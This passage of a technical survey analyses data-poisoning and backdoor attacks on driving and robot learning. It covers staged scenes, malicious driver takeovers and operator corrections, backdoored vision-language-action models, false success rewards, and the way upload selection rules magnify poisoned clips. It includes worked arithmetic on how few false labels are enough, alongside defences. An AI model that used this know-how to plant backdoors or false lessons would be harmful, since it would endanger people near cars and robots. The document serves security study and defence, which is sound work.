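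There are also reasons to doubt that staged scenes would work. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains that a wrong label forces a network to rely on the trigger, because nothing else in the image explains the label. When the label is correct, the network can classify the image correctly without the trigger. Consistent with this, *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes clean-label attacks as succeeding less often, even at higher poisoning rates. One exception is *Narcissus* (2022), which reports a clean-label backdoor in an image classifier that requires control of 0.05% of the data or less. However, its attacker designs the trigger with an algorithm and knows some of the training data. Nobody has shown that a handful of ordinary staged scenes can teach a false cue to a model trained on a whole fleet's recordings.

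Whether the attacker can use the cue later depends partly on whether a real object can set off the learned fault. The cone tests on real roads are fairly good evidence that it can. The cue can also be a pattern of movement, as in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), where other cars activate the fault by driving along particular paths.

The second question is whether the fault will still be there when the attacker returns. Liao and colleagues retrained a poisoned lane detector on clean data for 50 passes, and the attack's success rate on edited images fell only from 74% to 64%. A backdoor can survive a lot of training on clean data, but this one came from edited files with wrong annotations, which made up 10% of the training set. Patel and colleagues did not retrain their poisoned network on clean data, so their study doesn't show how long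 a staged cue would last. The attacker would also have to find out which release, if any, had learned the cue, and testing it in traffic would leave a recording even if the test failed.

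## Driver takeovers and operator corrections as false lessons

Unlike a bystander, a driver who takes over from the software supplies the steering and braking that training copies. Developers also have good reason to value a few seconds of takeover more than an hour of uneventful driving, because a takeover marks a place where the driver thought the policy was failing, and the correction shows what to do instead.

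Learning from corrections can greatly improve a robot's performance. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) trained robots on eight tasks, from hanging up a mug to preparing breakfast bowls. Their starting policies succeeded in 25.6% of attempts on average. Adding 100 human demonstrations per task raised the average to 58.3%, while adding 100 recordings that contained corrections raised it to 93.9%. A developer who sees results like these will want to learn as much as possible from each correction, and would train on a false one in the same way.

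### How training gives corrections extra weight

A policy trained only to copy demonstrations tends to drift, because a small error can lead it into a situation that no demonstration covers, where it makes a larger one. An older method, DAgger, lets the policy act and records what the expert would do in the situations it reaches. In some versions, control switches randomly between the human and the policy from one step to the next, which makes the controls feel sluggish and can make the human drive worse.

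Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, let the human decide when to take control and when to give it back. This is human-gated imitation learning:

action carried out = h · (human's action) + (1 − h) · (policy's action)

Here h is 1 while the human has control and 0 otherwise. The developer adds only the steps with h = 1 to the training data, each as a pair of what the policy sensed and what the human did. The developer then retrains the policy on the enlarged dataset and deploys it for another round. A dishonest human would therefore control both which situations enter the data and which action the policy learns for them.

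Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a two-lane road with parked cars, both in simulation and with a real car driving among simulated obstacles. They began with 10,000 demonstrated actions and added up to 2,000 corrections in each of five rounds. Corrections made up nearly half of the final data without any special weighting, because the method discards the policy's own steps.

A policy retrained without its own earlier steps may behave quite differently and make new mistakes. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, kept those steps without letting them outweigh the corrections. Their method, intervention-weighted regression, draws half of each training batch from corrections and half from the policy's own steps. They reasoned that operators step in at bottlenecks, where a small slip ruins the attempt, such as when a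 coffee pod has to slide into its holder. On a simulated coffee-making task, the method reached 87.5% success, compared with 69.6% for HG-DAgger.

The same weighting would help a poisoner. Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 steps, of which 10,000 are corrections, and 200 of those corrections are malicious. The malicious steps are 0.02% of the data and 2% of the corrections. If corrections fill half of each batch, then

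malicious share of training = ½ × 200 / 10,000 = 1%

A batch of 256 steps would contain two or three malicious ones on average. If every step were equally likely to be sampled, only about one malicious step would appear in every 20 batches. The poisoner's share doesn't depend on the size of the whole dataset, so another million steps of uncorrected driving would leave it at 1%, and only more honest corrections would reduce it.

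Honest corrections also become rarer as the policy improves. In experiments by Ai and colleagues, the time humans spent in control per attempt fell by 72% over four rounds. If the 9,800 honest corrections in the example also fell by 72% in a later round and the poisoner still supplied 200, the malicious share of corrections would rise from 2% to nearly 7%.

Some developers would not choose this weighting. Ai and colleagues compared SIRIUS, another method that draws half its examples from corrections, with HG-DAgger on two simulated tasks. SIRIUS scored 71.6% and 78.8%, while HG-DAgger scored 90.0% and 92.8%. But a developer who prefers HG-DAgger is still vulnerable to false corrections, because it discards the uncorrected driving that would otherwise dilute them.

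The timing of takeovers can matter too. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks and used the disagreement among them to measure the policy's "doubt". They set a danger threshold at the average doubt in the last quarter of the recorded takeovers, and suggested that a future system could switch to a more cautious controller when doubt exceeded that threshold. A person who deliberately took over only when doubt was very high would raise the threshold and delay the switch.

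An operator can also teach a false lesson by not intervening. Intervention-weighted regression trains the policy to imitate its own uncorrected steps, so an operator who lets a mistake pass helps to preserve it. Bad steps in the training data can do a lot of harm even when nobody intends it. When Ai and colleagues trained on everything they had recorded, including the policy's own errors, success at picking up strawberries ended at 10.8%, down from 53.2% before any corrections. On their other simulated task, the same approach worked almost as well as HG-DAgger.

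### A hidden cue in a simulated driver

Kalra et al. ran the closest experiment to a poisoned driving lesson. They trained a policy to play a car-racing game by copying recorded drives, using 96×96-pixel images and five possible actions. Before training, the attacker added a 3×3-pixel red patch to the corner of some frames in which the recorded action was to accelerate. The patch appeared in 5% of the acceleration frames, or 2.31% of all frames. The recorded actions stayed correct, so this was a clean-label poison.

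The poisoned policy learned to accelerate when the patch was visible. It accelerated in 96.45% of test frames with the patch in one set of runs and about 100% in another, compared with 30.80% for a policy trained on clean data. Without the patch, the poisoned policy drove almost normally, with an average score of 838.99 compared with 841.28 for the clean policy.

Controlling single frames did not always cause a crash. When the patch appeared at 100 random moments in a drive, the average score fell only from about 833 to 795. Kalra et al. then showed it at moments when the policy assigned a very high probability to some other action, for example in a sharp bend, and the average fell to about −4,700. To time the patch this way, an attacker must read the policy's output probabilities during the drive, which somebody at the roadside could not do.

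The attacker in this experiment edited stored images. The demonstrations came from a trained software agent and involved no human takeovers. A driver can't paste a patch into the corner of a frame, but one who made sensible corrections whenever a certain object was in view would produce data with a similar structure. No published study seems to have tested this, or to have trained a driving model on any malicious takeovers uploaded by drivers.

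Other systems that learn during use raise the same general concern. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), which trains a language model on its exchanges with users, warns that a malicious user could reward harmful answers. The paper doesn't test this attack, so it doesn't help estimate how well such an attack would work on a car.

### False demonstrations for robot arms

The attacks in VLA studies are closer to a malicious correction in one respect, because the attacker also changes the recorded actions. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built an attack called BackdoorVLA. In 4% of the demonstrations, they added an object to the scene and the word "magic" to the instruction, then replaced the robot's movements with a sequence of their own. One such sequence had the robot pick up a piece of fried chicken and drop it into a rubbish bin.

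In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) planted a single action, opening the gripper. They added a red circle to the camera image while the robot was holding something, and changed the recorded gripper command from closed to open for eight consecutive steps. In simulation, this worked with 0.31% of the recordings altered, or about one of 432.

| Experiment | Model and setting | Recordings altered | Attack success |
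|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | OpenVLA, simulation | 4% | 75% |
| Li and colleagues | SpatialVLA, simulation | 4% | 52% |
| Li and colleagues | π0-fast, simulation | 4% | 43% or 48% (the paper gives both) |
| Li and colleagues | π0-fast, real arm | 4% | 50% |
| Xu and colleagues | OpenVLA, simulation | 0.31% | 99% |
| Xu and colleagues | π0-fast, real arm | 4% | 20% |

The success rates measure different things. BackdoorVLA had to make the robot carry out a whole planted sequence, while DropVLA only had to open the gripper at the right moment. Both real-robot figures come from 200 trials. Li and colleagues also report 20% on a real arm for the TabVLA attack, which appears to be an earlier version of DropVLA, so this figure is probably not independent of DropVLA's.

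The change of model alone doesn't explain the fall from 99% to 20%, because TabVLA had worked in more than 90% of simulated trials on π0-fast. Xu and colleagues point to the cue's position in the image. Their real cue was a blue cube that stayed still while the camera moved with the arm, so its position in the image changed. In simulation, moving the red circle from the corner to the middle of the image had cut the success rate from 99.5% to 0.5%. A cue that an operator put into real recordings would also move around in the image. That might make it harder to learn, though a network that learned it in many positions might also recognise it in more of them.

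BackdoorVLA kept more of its effectiveness on the real arm, but its cue included a spoken or typed word, which a bystander usually can't add to a robot's instructions. In simulation, the attack's average success rate was 46% with only an object as the cue, compared with 58% for the object and word together. The real robot with the backdoor also completed only 60% of its ordinary tasks, so it was not dependable when the attack was inactive.

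Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, used physical objects as backdoor triggers to give the robot a different goal. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting such backdoors, includes recordings of this attack on a real arm. The arm is told to put a carrot in a pot, but when an aubergine is in the scene, it picks up a knife instead and moves it towards the middle of the workspace. The recordings show that the attack can work on a real machine, but a single example isn't enough to tell how often it does.

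In *State Backdoor* (2026), the cue is instead the robot's starting position. Operators who reset a robot between attempts, as in the 96-robot experiment described earlier, may be able to choose that position without adding an object that a reviewer could notice.

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the danger of the physical-object attack as a few mislabelled interactions hidden in a massive dataset. A dishonest operator could in principle supply those interactions, but a real takeover would leave more traces than an edited file. In the DropVLA recordings, the gripper command is "open" while the images still show the robot holding the object. If an operator really opened the gripper, the video would show the object falling, and the attempt would probably be labelled a failure. These studies are good evidence that a VLA can learn a false lesson from a few recordings,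 but much weaker evidence that an operator could teach it one unnoticed.

### Whether honest drivers would outvote a poisoner

A crude attack using harmful corrections should have little effect. A reviewer can see the car swerve in the video, and a few bad examples shouldn't matter much if many drivers handle the same kind of junction well. The second point follows from the imitation loss L from the first section. For a network flexible enough to fit the data exactly, L is smallest when the policy gives each action a probability equal to the share of people who took it in that situation. If 10 of 1,000 takeovers show pointless braking, the policy learns to brake there with a probability of 1%.

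But honest drivers can outvote the poisoner only in situations that the network treats as the same. Suppose the ten poisoned takeovers all happen behind an unusual trailer, and only two of the 990 honest ones do, neither of which involves braking. Among takeovers with the trailer, the share with braking is

10 / (10 + 2) = 83%

If honest drivers had met the trailer 200 times without braking, the share would be 10/210, or about 5%. These numbers are invented, and a real network would not separate the two cases so neatly. Because it generalises between similar scenes, the other honest takeovers would lower the 83%, but only an experiment could show by how much.

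A reviewer might not catch this, because easing off behind a wide trailer looks like ordinary caution. Each correction is plausible by itself, and they teach the wrong lesson only when combined, as in the earlier example of drivers braking for a ball near an unusual sign. The racing-game experiment shows that a policy can learn such a pattern. But the red patch in that experiment looked the same in every frame where it appeared, and it appeared in more than 2% of the data. A trailer on a real road looks different depending on distance, angle and light, and ten takeovers would be a tiny share of a fleet's corrections.

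The attack needs repeated takeovers, which makes it easier to detect. A developer who grouped takeovers by driver would find that one car had supplied ten of the twelve behind the trailer. The attacker could hide this by spreading the takeovers over several accounts, but would need more people or more cars. A quiet place could be a better target than a rare object. If one company's vans make nearly all the trips through a depot gate, there may be no other drivers whose actions contradict theirs.

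Developers can also limit when an operator may intervene. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or success looks unlikely. A dishonest operator who may act only on request can still give a bad correction but can't choose when to give it. This suits a supervised robot better than a car, whose driver must be free to take over at any time. It also helps to store the policy's proposed action next to the human's, as Ai and colleagues do. A reviewer can then see what the takeover changed, though not which action was right.

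### Malice, poor skill and honest disagreement

Honest operators can differ widely in how much they intervene. Ai and colleagues had three people with different amounts of experience teach a robot to hang up a mug, in three rounds of 25 attempts each. The operators controlled 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4% of the robot's activity in the first round, and 11.8%, 19.9% and 14.7% over all three rounds. A rule that flagged anyone with at least twice their colleagues' share would have flagged the second operator in the first round, even though that person was honest. With only three operators and one task, the study can't show how wide the normal range is, and it didn't compare the quality of their corrections.

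Mandlekar and colleagues also used three operators for the coffee task. The final success rate was 87.5%, with a standard deviation of 9.4 percentage points. Some of that variation comes from chance in training rather than differences in the operators' skill. With this much variation, a somewhat worse policy after one person's corrections is poor evidence of sabotage.

Even skilled people correct badly in some conditions. Kelly and colleagues cite research on shared control in which people overreacted when they sensed that a machine was limiting their control. Pilots trying to steady an aircraft can make it swing more for a similar reason. Human-gated learning reduces the problem by giving the human full control during a correction, but an alarmed driver may still swerve too far.

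People also know things that the sensors don't record. Kelly and colleagues model this mathematically by having the human act on the full state of the world and the policy only on its observation. If a driver pulls over because a passenger feels ill, the recording may show a car stopping beside a bakery for no visible reason. A reviewer couldn't tell this from a deliberate attempt to teach the car to stop at bakeries, and training would use both clips the same way.

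Drivers' corrections can also conflict because of honest disagreement. One driver takes over to leave a cyclist more room, and another because the car is waiting too long to pass. Each would call the other's correction a mistake. If many drivers share a preference, their corrections show how people want the car to behave, even when the developer would have chosen differently.

These causes should leave different traces. Poor skill should produce errors in many kinds of situation and improve with practice. The operator who began at 34.6% needed to intervene less in later rounds, although the policy was also improving. A shared preference should appear among unconnected drivers. A deliberate attack would concentrate on one cue or place and persist after updates. But a parent who takes over every morning outside the same school, and who may be the only driver who knows that children run out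 from behind the bins there, also leaves a concentrated and persistent pattern.

Developers can leave a doubtful correction out of training without proving malice. *Physical AI* notes that collecting corrections helps only if they are accurate and cover the relevant failures. Removing every unusual takeover would probably make the remaining corrections more accurate, but it would also remove many of the rare cases that developers collect fleet data to find.

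## False rewards and false reports of success

A success label records whether a whole attempt succeeded but, unlike a correction, includes no action. Falsifying the label can still change which actions the robot learns to prefer.

### From the last step back to the first

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, analyse attacks on Q-learning, one of the simplest ways to estimate which actions lead to success. After each step, the software updates one number:

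Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in situation s, r is the reward the robot received for that step, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next situation, s′. α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ, which is a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a robot reaches for a cup, grips it, carries it and puts it down so badly that it falls off the table, but somebody marks the attempt as a success. If α is 1, γ is 0.9 and all the estimates start at zero, the software's first pass through the recording gives the bad placement a value of 1. The second pass gives carrying the cup a value of 0.9. After four passes, the false label has also raised the value of gripping to 0.81 and reaching to 0.73.

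The error can also spread to other recordings. If another attempt reaches a situation that also appears in the false recording, the max term passes the inflated value back to that attempt's earlier actions. Wang and colleagues, who trained the 16-robot fleet, count this ability to combine partial progress from different attempts as an advantage of reinforcement learning, and it is one when the labels are correct.

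Some systems directly assign a value to every step of an attempt based on its outcome, so a single wrong label of success or failure changes the target at every step. *V-VLAPS* (2026), a paper on planning for VLAs, gives a step n steps before the end a target of γⁿ if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. With γ at 0.99, one false success raises the target 100 steps before the end from 0 to 0.37. *π∗0.6* (2025), which describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, trains a value network to predict how many steps remain until success, as a negative number, and gives failed attempts a large negative value.

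These networks average over many recordings, so one false label among thousands of similar attempts should have little effect. But Wang and colleagues deliberately make their value estimate optimistic, partly to preserve rare but repeatable successes that an average would hide. The software might be unable to distinguish a small cluster of false successes from these real ones, although nobody seems to have tested this.

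In the 96-robot system, a false success adds bad actions to those the policy copies, and the failure-guided retrieval in *Learning from Fleet Experience* may then give them extra weight. The software takes up to three seconds of recording from shortly before a real failure, searches the stored successes for similar moments, and trains more on the closest matches, typically ten. A failure marked as a success probably resembles other failures more closely than a real success does, so the search could pick it often. This is an inference from the design, not a measured result, but it would also apply to honest labelling mistakes. The system keeps only its most recent successes, so the false one eventually drops out, but by then the policy has already trained on it.

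### The label, the detector and the outcome

For a robot that puts bottles on a shop shelf, the most direct attack is for the person who judges its attempts to mark a fallen bottle as a success. This requires a labeller's or operator's access, and anyone who rewatches the video can find the false label because the bottle is on the floor.

If software judges whether a task succeeded, an attacker can deceive the software. For example, a camera might count a slot as filled when it detects the front of a bottle, so a picture of a bottle at the back of the shelf would register as a filled slot. This is an evasion attack on the detector, and the detector's mistake then poisons the policy. Zhang and colleagues give an example from conversation software that learns from users' moods. A user can make the software record a negative reward by answering a friendly remark with anger, without altering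 the stored number directly.

The attacker can also change what really happens. For example, a shopper could steady every bottle that the robot puts down carelessly, so that those attempts succeed. The success labels would be correct, so an audit would find nothing wrong with them, but the robot would learn that careless placement works when it works only if someone helps. A kind customer could teach the same false lesson by accident. The attacker has to be present for each attempt, however, and the video may show their hand.

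With all three methods, the learner receives a 1 when it should have received a 0. Whether that matters depends on how many times it happens and how good the alternatives are.

### When a fleet outvotes one robot

Suppose a careful grasp succeeds 90% of the time and a careless one 60%. An attacker turns a fraction f of the careless failures into reported successes. The careless grasp then appears to succeed at a rate of

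60% + 40% · f

The careless grasp overtakes the careful one only if the attacker falsifies more than 75% of the careless failures (f > 0.75). In 1,000 careless attempts, that means more than 300 of the 400 failures.

If the careless grasp instead succeeds 85% of the time, its apparent rate is 85% + 15% · f, and f only has to exceed one third for the policy to switch. That takes just over 50 false labels in 1,000 careless attempts, about a sixth as many as before. Switching then lowers the policy's real success rate by only 5 percentage points. But the attacker may be after a different kind of harm, since a grasp that nearly always works may still scratch the goods or trap somebody's fingers.

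Suppose the attacker controls the labels of one robot in a fleet of 16, and every robot tries each grasp the same number of times. Even if the attacker reports every careless failure on that robot as a success, f across the fleet is 1/16. The careless grasp's reported success rate rises from 60% to 62.5%, or from 85% to 85.9%, and the careful grasp still has the higher rate in both cases.

The attacker can do better by also marking careful successes as failures, because when both grasps usually work, there are many more successes to mark down than failures to mark up. If every careful success on the attacker's robot is marked as a failure, the careful grasp's success rate across the fleet drops from 90% to 84.4%. That is below the careless grasp's 85%, so false reports from one robot in 16 can reverse a close ranking. The attack would be conspicuous, though. Even with every careless failure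 marked as a success, the attacker would have to falsify about 72% of the careful successes, and that robot's careful grasps would then appear to work a quarter of the time, compared with 90% on the other robots.

The fleet's protection disappears in a situation that only the attacker's robot meets, such as one shop's oddly shaped shelf. The other 15 robots supply no labels for it. If the robot tries the careless grasp there 20 times and the results match the true rates, a few false successes are enough:

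| Careless grasp's true rate | f needed to overtake the careful grasp | Apparent rates with one robot in 16 falsifying everything | False successes needed in 20 attempts at the odd shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | more than 75% | careless 62.5%, careful 84.4% | 7 of 8 failures |
| 85% | more than 33% | careless 85.9%, careful 84.4% | 2 of 3 failures |

With so few attempts, even data that nobody has tampered with is unreliable. If the robot tried each of two grasps 20 times, and their true success rates were 85% and 90%, the worse grasp would succeed more often by chance a little under a quarter of the time. As with the takeovers behind the unusual trailer, what a real network learned elsewhere should make its estimate more accurate.

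Reversing the ranking is not always necessary. The method that Wang and colleagues use moves the policy towards a target in which

new probability ∝ old probability · exp(Q / λ)

where λ sets how strongly the policy reacts to differences in value. With λ at 0.1 (an invented figure) and two grasps that start out equally likely, a true gap of 30 percentage points leaves the careless grasp with a probability of 4.7%. If one robot in 16 reports all its careless failures as successes, the probability rises to 6.0%. The damage grows gradually with the number of false labels, and there is no safe amount below which nothing changes.

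### How large a false reward must be

The theory of reward poisoning asks a related question: if an attacker can change rewards during training, what can they force the learner to do? Zhang and colleagues let the attacker add or subtract up to Δ at every step. Repeated over a long task, such changes can shift a value estimate by at most

Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ / (1 − γ)

An attacker who pushes the best action down and another one up can therefore close a gap of no more than twice that amount. This leads to two thresholds for a gap g between the values of two actions:

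- if Δ < (1 − γ) · g / 2, the attack eventually fails
- if Δ > (1 + γ) · g / 2, the attacker can make the learner prefer the worse action

For the first threshold, g is the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any situation. For the second, it is the largest gap the attacker has to overcome. In a decision with only one step, γ is 0 and both formulas give g/2. In long tasks, γ is close to 1 and the thresholds differ widely. At γ = 0.99, for the same g, the first is g/200 and the second is almost g. The theory does not determine what happens between the two thresholds.

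The paper's running example is a row of five positions with a goal at one end, where the attacker wants the learner to walk into the wall at the other end. The attack is impossible below 0.0069 and always possible above 0.132. It also worked in tests at 0.1, so the second threshold is higher than necessary. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers design rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions. The grasps illustrate why, since the 60% grasp is far harder to promote than the 85% one.

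An attack works faster if the attacker can see the learner's current estimates. A non-adaptive attack fixes its false rewards in advance and must wait for the learner to happen upon every situation. In the worst case, the wait grows exponentially with the number of situations. An adaptive attack reads the learner's estimates and uses temporary rewards to steer it towards chosen situations. The time then grows much more slowly, provided the attacker wants to change behaviour in only a few situations and can change the rewards by a large enough amount. In the five-position example, a non-adaptive attack with Δ = 0.2 needed about 9,400 steps on average to enforce the chosen behaviour, and an adaptive attack with Δ = 1 needed about 30, though part of the difference comes from the larger Δ.

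These thresholds don't carry over directly to a robot fleet. They limit the size of each false reward but not the number, so the attacker can alter every step of every attempt. A false success label changes the reward by the largest possible amount, but a labeller gives only one label per attempt, and only for the attempts they judge.

### Attacks without knowledge of the learner

Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) study a more limited attacker in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*. This attacker knows neither the learning algorithm nor how the environment responds to actions, and may corrupt between 0.5% and 20% of the training steps. The attacker's only aim is to make the system learn a bad policy. They tested six deep-learning algorithms on eight standard simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a two-legged figure walk.

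False rewards at random moments usually did little harm. Rewards that consistently penalised certain actions were much more damaging in most tests, although they did not work in a few, including some on a simulated moon landing. This attack also requires falsifying few rewards, because the learner soon stops trying the penalised actions.

Random labelling errors do less harm than the same number of errors made maliciously in favour of one grasp. If a tired operator gets 10% of all labels wrong regardless of the grasp, the careful grasp's apparent success rate falls from 90% to 82% and the other grasp's from 60% to 58%. The gap narrows from 30 points to 24, but the order stays the same.

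Even this attacker sees each situation, action and reward during training, and can change the reward immediately. An operator who gives one label per attempt can't penalise a single movement in the middle of a three-minute task, because the label applies to the whole attempt, including the parts the attacker doesn't want to change.

### Why some tasks resist false rewards

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines which tasks an attacker can't corrupt with only a little tampering, even when the learner has no special defence. It studies linear decision processes, in which the reward and the probability of each possible next situation are weighted sums of features that describe the current situation and action.

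Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues test whether an attacker can steer a learner toward a chosen action with total tampering that grows more slowly than the number of attempts. They look for a false reward function that makes the chosen action better than every alternative by a margin ε, leaves the reward for that action unchanged, and stays within a fixed size. The task is attackable exactly when the largest possible ε is above zero. Leaving the chosen action's reward unchanged limits the tampering, because the attacker no longer has to change anything once the learner takes that action.

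Some tasks fail this test because the attacker cannot change the value of each action separately. Suppose a medium grip has features exactly halfway between those of a soft grip and a hard one. Its value is then always the average of their values, and no false reward can raise it above both.

The team tested the prediction on simulated versions of three control tasks, using learned features. Where the test predicted a successful attack, the learner adopted the attacker's policy in 97% to 100% of cases. Where it predicted resistance, the attack failed in 88% to 93% of cases. The guarantee applies only to the simplified linear version, and the same task could be classified as attackable or resistant depending on which features the software learned. A developer could use such a test to compare designs, but it would be unwise to rely on it for a robot that sees through cameras.

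In the main version of the theory, the attacker knows the whole environment. In a second version, the attacker has to estimate it but still watches every step and replaces the learner's rewards. The paper's real-world example is training in an untrusted simulator whose reward signal somebody has tampered with, an attack that would suit a supplier or an insider.

### Reasoning back to the true rewards

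Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a defence based on the assumption that the attacker changed the rewards as little as possible while making a chosen policy the best by some margin. Such an attack leaves a recognisable pattern, in which the policies that the attacker had to push down all end up exactly that margin below the chosen policy. Pushing them further would have required larger changes to the rewards.

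The defender uses this pattern to find every set of true rewards that could have produced the observed ones, then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those sets. If the assumptions hold, the policy's true score is at least as high as its score under the poisoned rewards. In two small simulated worlds, with 9 and 18 situations, the defender's policy did clearly better than the one the attacker wanted.

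The defender has to guess an upper limit for the attacker's margin. If the guess is too low, the defence returns the policy that the attacker chose. If it is too high and nobody has attacked, the defence may reject the best policy. Random noise added to the rewards after the attack also made the defence less effective, because it blurred the pattern. The method needs a short, complete list of situations, which a robot with cameras doesn't have. An operator who turns a 0 into a 1 is not making the smallest possible change, so the attack may not leave the traces that the defence relies on.

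All four papers assume an attacker with access that no bystander has. A shopper can't read a robot's value estimates or rewrite its rewards, and usually won't know whether an attempt counted as a success. They can deceive a detector or change an outcome, but only on the few attempts they are near. A paid operator's access is closer to what the papers assume. Operators see the situation and the action, decide the reward for each attempt they judge, and can watch whether the robot's habits are changing. They could adapt their false labels to those changes, though far more crudely than an attacker who reads the estimates directly. The papers are good evidence that false rewards can control a learner, but they are a poor guide to how many an outsider could introduce.

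### Safe-looking recordings and a corrupted simulator

A data supplier may be able to influence rewards without changing any labels. Developers have begun to train robots partly on synthetic experience from world models, networks that predict what a robot would see next. In Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026), *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, the attacker is a company that sells robot recordings. It subtly changes the video but not the recorded actions. The recordings look safe, and a policy trained on them directly would behave normally. But when a developer uses them as starting points for a world model, the model generates corrupted synthetic experience.

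The team demonstrated the whole chain, from corrupted synthetic experience to a backdoored reinforcement-learning policy, in a simple simulated navigation task. When the trigger was absent, the policy did about as well as a clean one. In the terms used above, the attack changed the consequences of actions, but only those the world model predicted.

The result for VLAs is a proof of concept. The team got a world model to generate videos of a robot arm doing something dangerous instead of its assigned task, with success rates that varied widely between scenes. They did not train a VLA on these videos because they judged the synthetic data too poor for training even without an attack. In some videos, objects appeared from nowhere.

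The attacker also needs detailed access to the world model's internals. Rathbun and colleagues consider this realistic because large world models are so expensive to train that many developers will use public ones. They acknowledge that they have not tested the attack in a realistic training system. A developer who buys recordings would still be wise to inspect both the recordings and the videos the world model generates from them. The automatic safety checks the team tried on the generated videos were unreliable or did not work at all.

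## Getting chosen scenes selected for training

A staged scene, a false correction or a false success label affects the shared model only if the developer trains on the recording, and most recordings from a large car fleet never leave the car. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) explains that common situations fill most of any driving record while rare or dangerous ones hardly appear, so keeping everything costs a lot and adds little. Cars on a mobile network have to upload a far smaller share of their recordings than the robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, which had a dedicated 30-gigabit-per-second link to the cloud and could send every finished attempt, at about 1.6 gigabytes for one packed phone.

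### What upload rules look for

Some upload rules evaluate each recording separately. They may check a signal against a threshold to detect hard braking or a crash, or they may detect a rare object. They may also compare a model's prediction with what happened. In shadow evaluation, for example, a new model runs on live inputs without controlling the car, and the car can save the clip when the driver's action differs from what the model would have done. Other rules compare the recording with the developer's existing data and give high scores to scenes that are new or in short supply. A model's low confidence can also make a scene more likely to be selected.

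*Beyond the Beep* (2026) describes this kind of selection in a dashcam fleet. An early collision-warning model scored millions of drives, and human annotators reviewed the clips it rated as risky. The team also searched for rare scenes such as animal crossings and snow.

All these rules favour surprising scenes, and someone who stages a scene can make it surprising. A ball rolled into the road may cause both hard braking and a disagreement between driver and model, and the person who rolled it doesn't need to know the braking threshold.

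But adding a surprise to get a clip uploaded also changes what the clip teaches. If the attacker adds a ball to an uneventful billboard scene, the clip records the car braking. Rules that select clips for hard braking or disagreement should therefore make it easier to teach a car to brake for no reason than to ignore a red light. A rule that selects clips with new objects might still keep the first few billboard clips.

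Selection can also help the developer, because a rule that uploads clips where the driver and the car disagree would capture useful examples of drivers correcting cars misled by stickers.

### From 0.001% to 0.5%

Suppose a fleet records 10 million clips and uploads 10,000 of them. An attacker has staged 100 of the 10 million, and 50 of those pass the upload rules. (All these numbers are invented.) The attacker's share is then

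before selection: 100 / 10,000,000 = 0.001%

after selection: 50 / 10,000 = 0.5%

Half the staged clips were lost, but their share grew by a factor of 500, which is their pass rate divided by the pass rate of all clips (50% / 0.1%). A more selective fleet therefore gives a successful attacker more influence over the data it keeps. If staged clips passed at the earlier example's rate of one in 200, their share would still grow fivefold.

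Developers usually add the uploads to older data, which dilutes them again. In a training set of a million clips, 50 staged ones make up 0.005%, though they have more influence if the developer gives extra weight to new or difficult clips, as some do with corrections.

Selection can also remove the evidence against a false lesson. In the earlier example of needless braking behind an unusual trailer, clips from 200 honest drivers who passed it without braking would have outweighed the poisoner's ten. A rule that selects only clips with hard braking would keep those ten and discard all 200 honest ones.

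### Attacks on active learning

Researchers have studied this problem in active learning, in which a model picks the examples that people should label. A common method is to pick the examples the model is least sure about, measured by entropy:

H(x) = − sum of p · log₂ p over the possible labels

Here p is the probability the model gives to each label. With two labels, H is 1 if the model gives each a probability of 50% and about 0.08 if it gives one of them 99%. An attacker who can make the model uncertain about poisoned examples can get them selected.

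In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this weakness to plant clean-label backdoors in image classifiers. The attacker controlled 0.5% or 1% of a pool of new, unlabelled images, and the developer labelled a tenth of the pool. On one set of everyday pictures, with 0.5% of the pool poisoned, entropy-based selection picked 89% of the poisoned images, while random selection picked about 9%. Poisoned images therefore made up about 4.5% of the newly labelled images, nine times their share of the pool. The backdoor worked in 44% of tests, compared with 16% under random selection.

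The study's best-known figure, an attack success rate of up to 94%, comes from pictures of house numbers with a poisoning budget of 1%. That figure overstates the selection trick's contribution, because the same backdoor succeeded in 75% to 84% of tests when the developer chose images at random. Another backdoor trigger failed on the house numbers even when every poisoned image got into training, so an example that is likely to be selected may still teach the model nothing.

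The attack also required full access to the model. When Zhi and colleagues prepared the poison on a different model, it worked no better than when training images were selected at random, because the two models' predictions were uncertain on different images. Keeping a fleet's model secret should therefore help protect it from this attack.

Keeping only the selection rule secret gives less protection. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (Müller and Böttinger, 2021) tested an attacker who knew neither the rule nor the final classifier, only the public network that turned images into features. That network produced similar features for all the poisoned images, but their correct labels differed, so the classifier remained uncertain about them. The system selected all 500 poisoned images for labelling, though clean ones outnumbered them eight to one, and the classifier's accuracy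 fell from 86% to 34%. Retraining the public network along with the classifier removed the effect completely, but that needs far more labelled data than these small experiments used.

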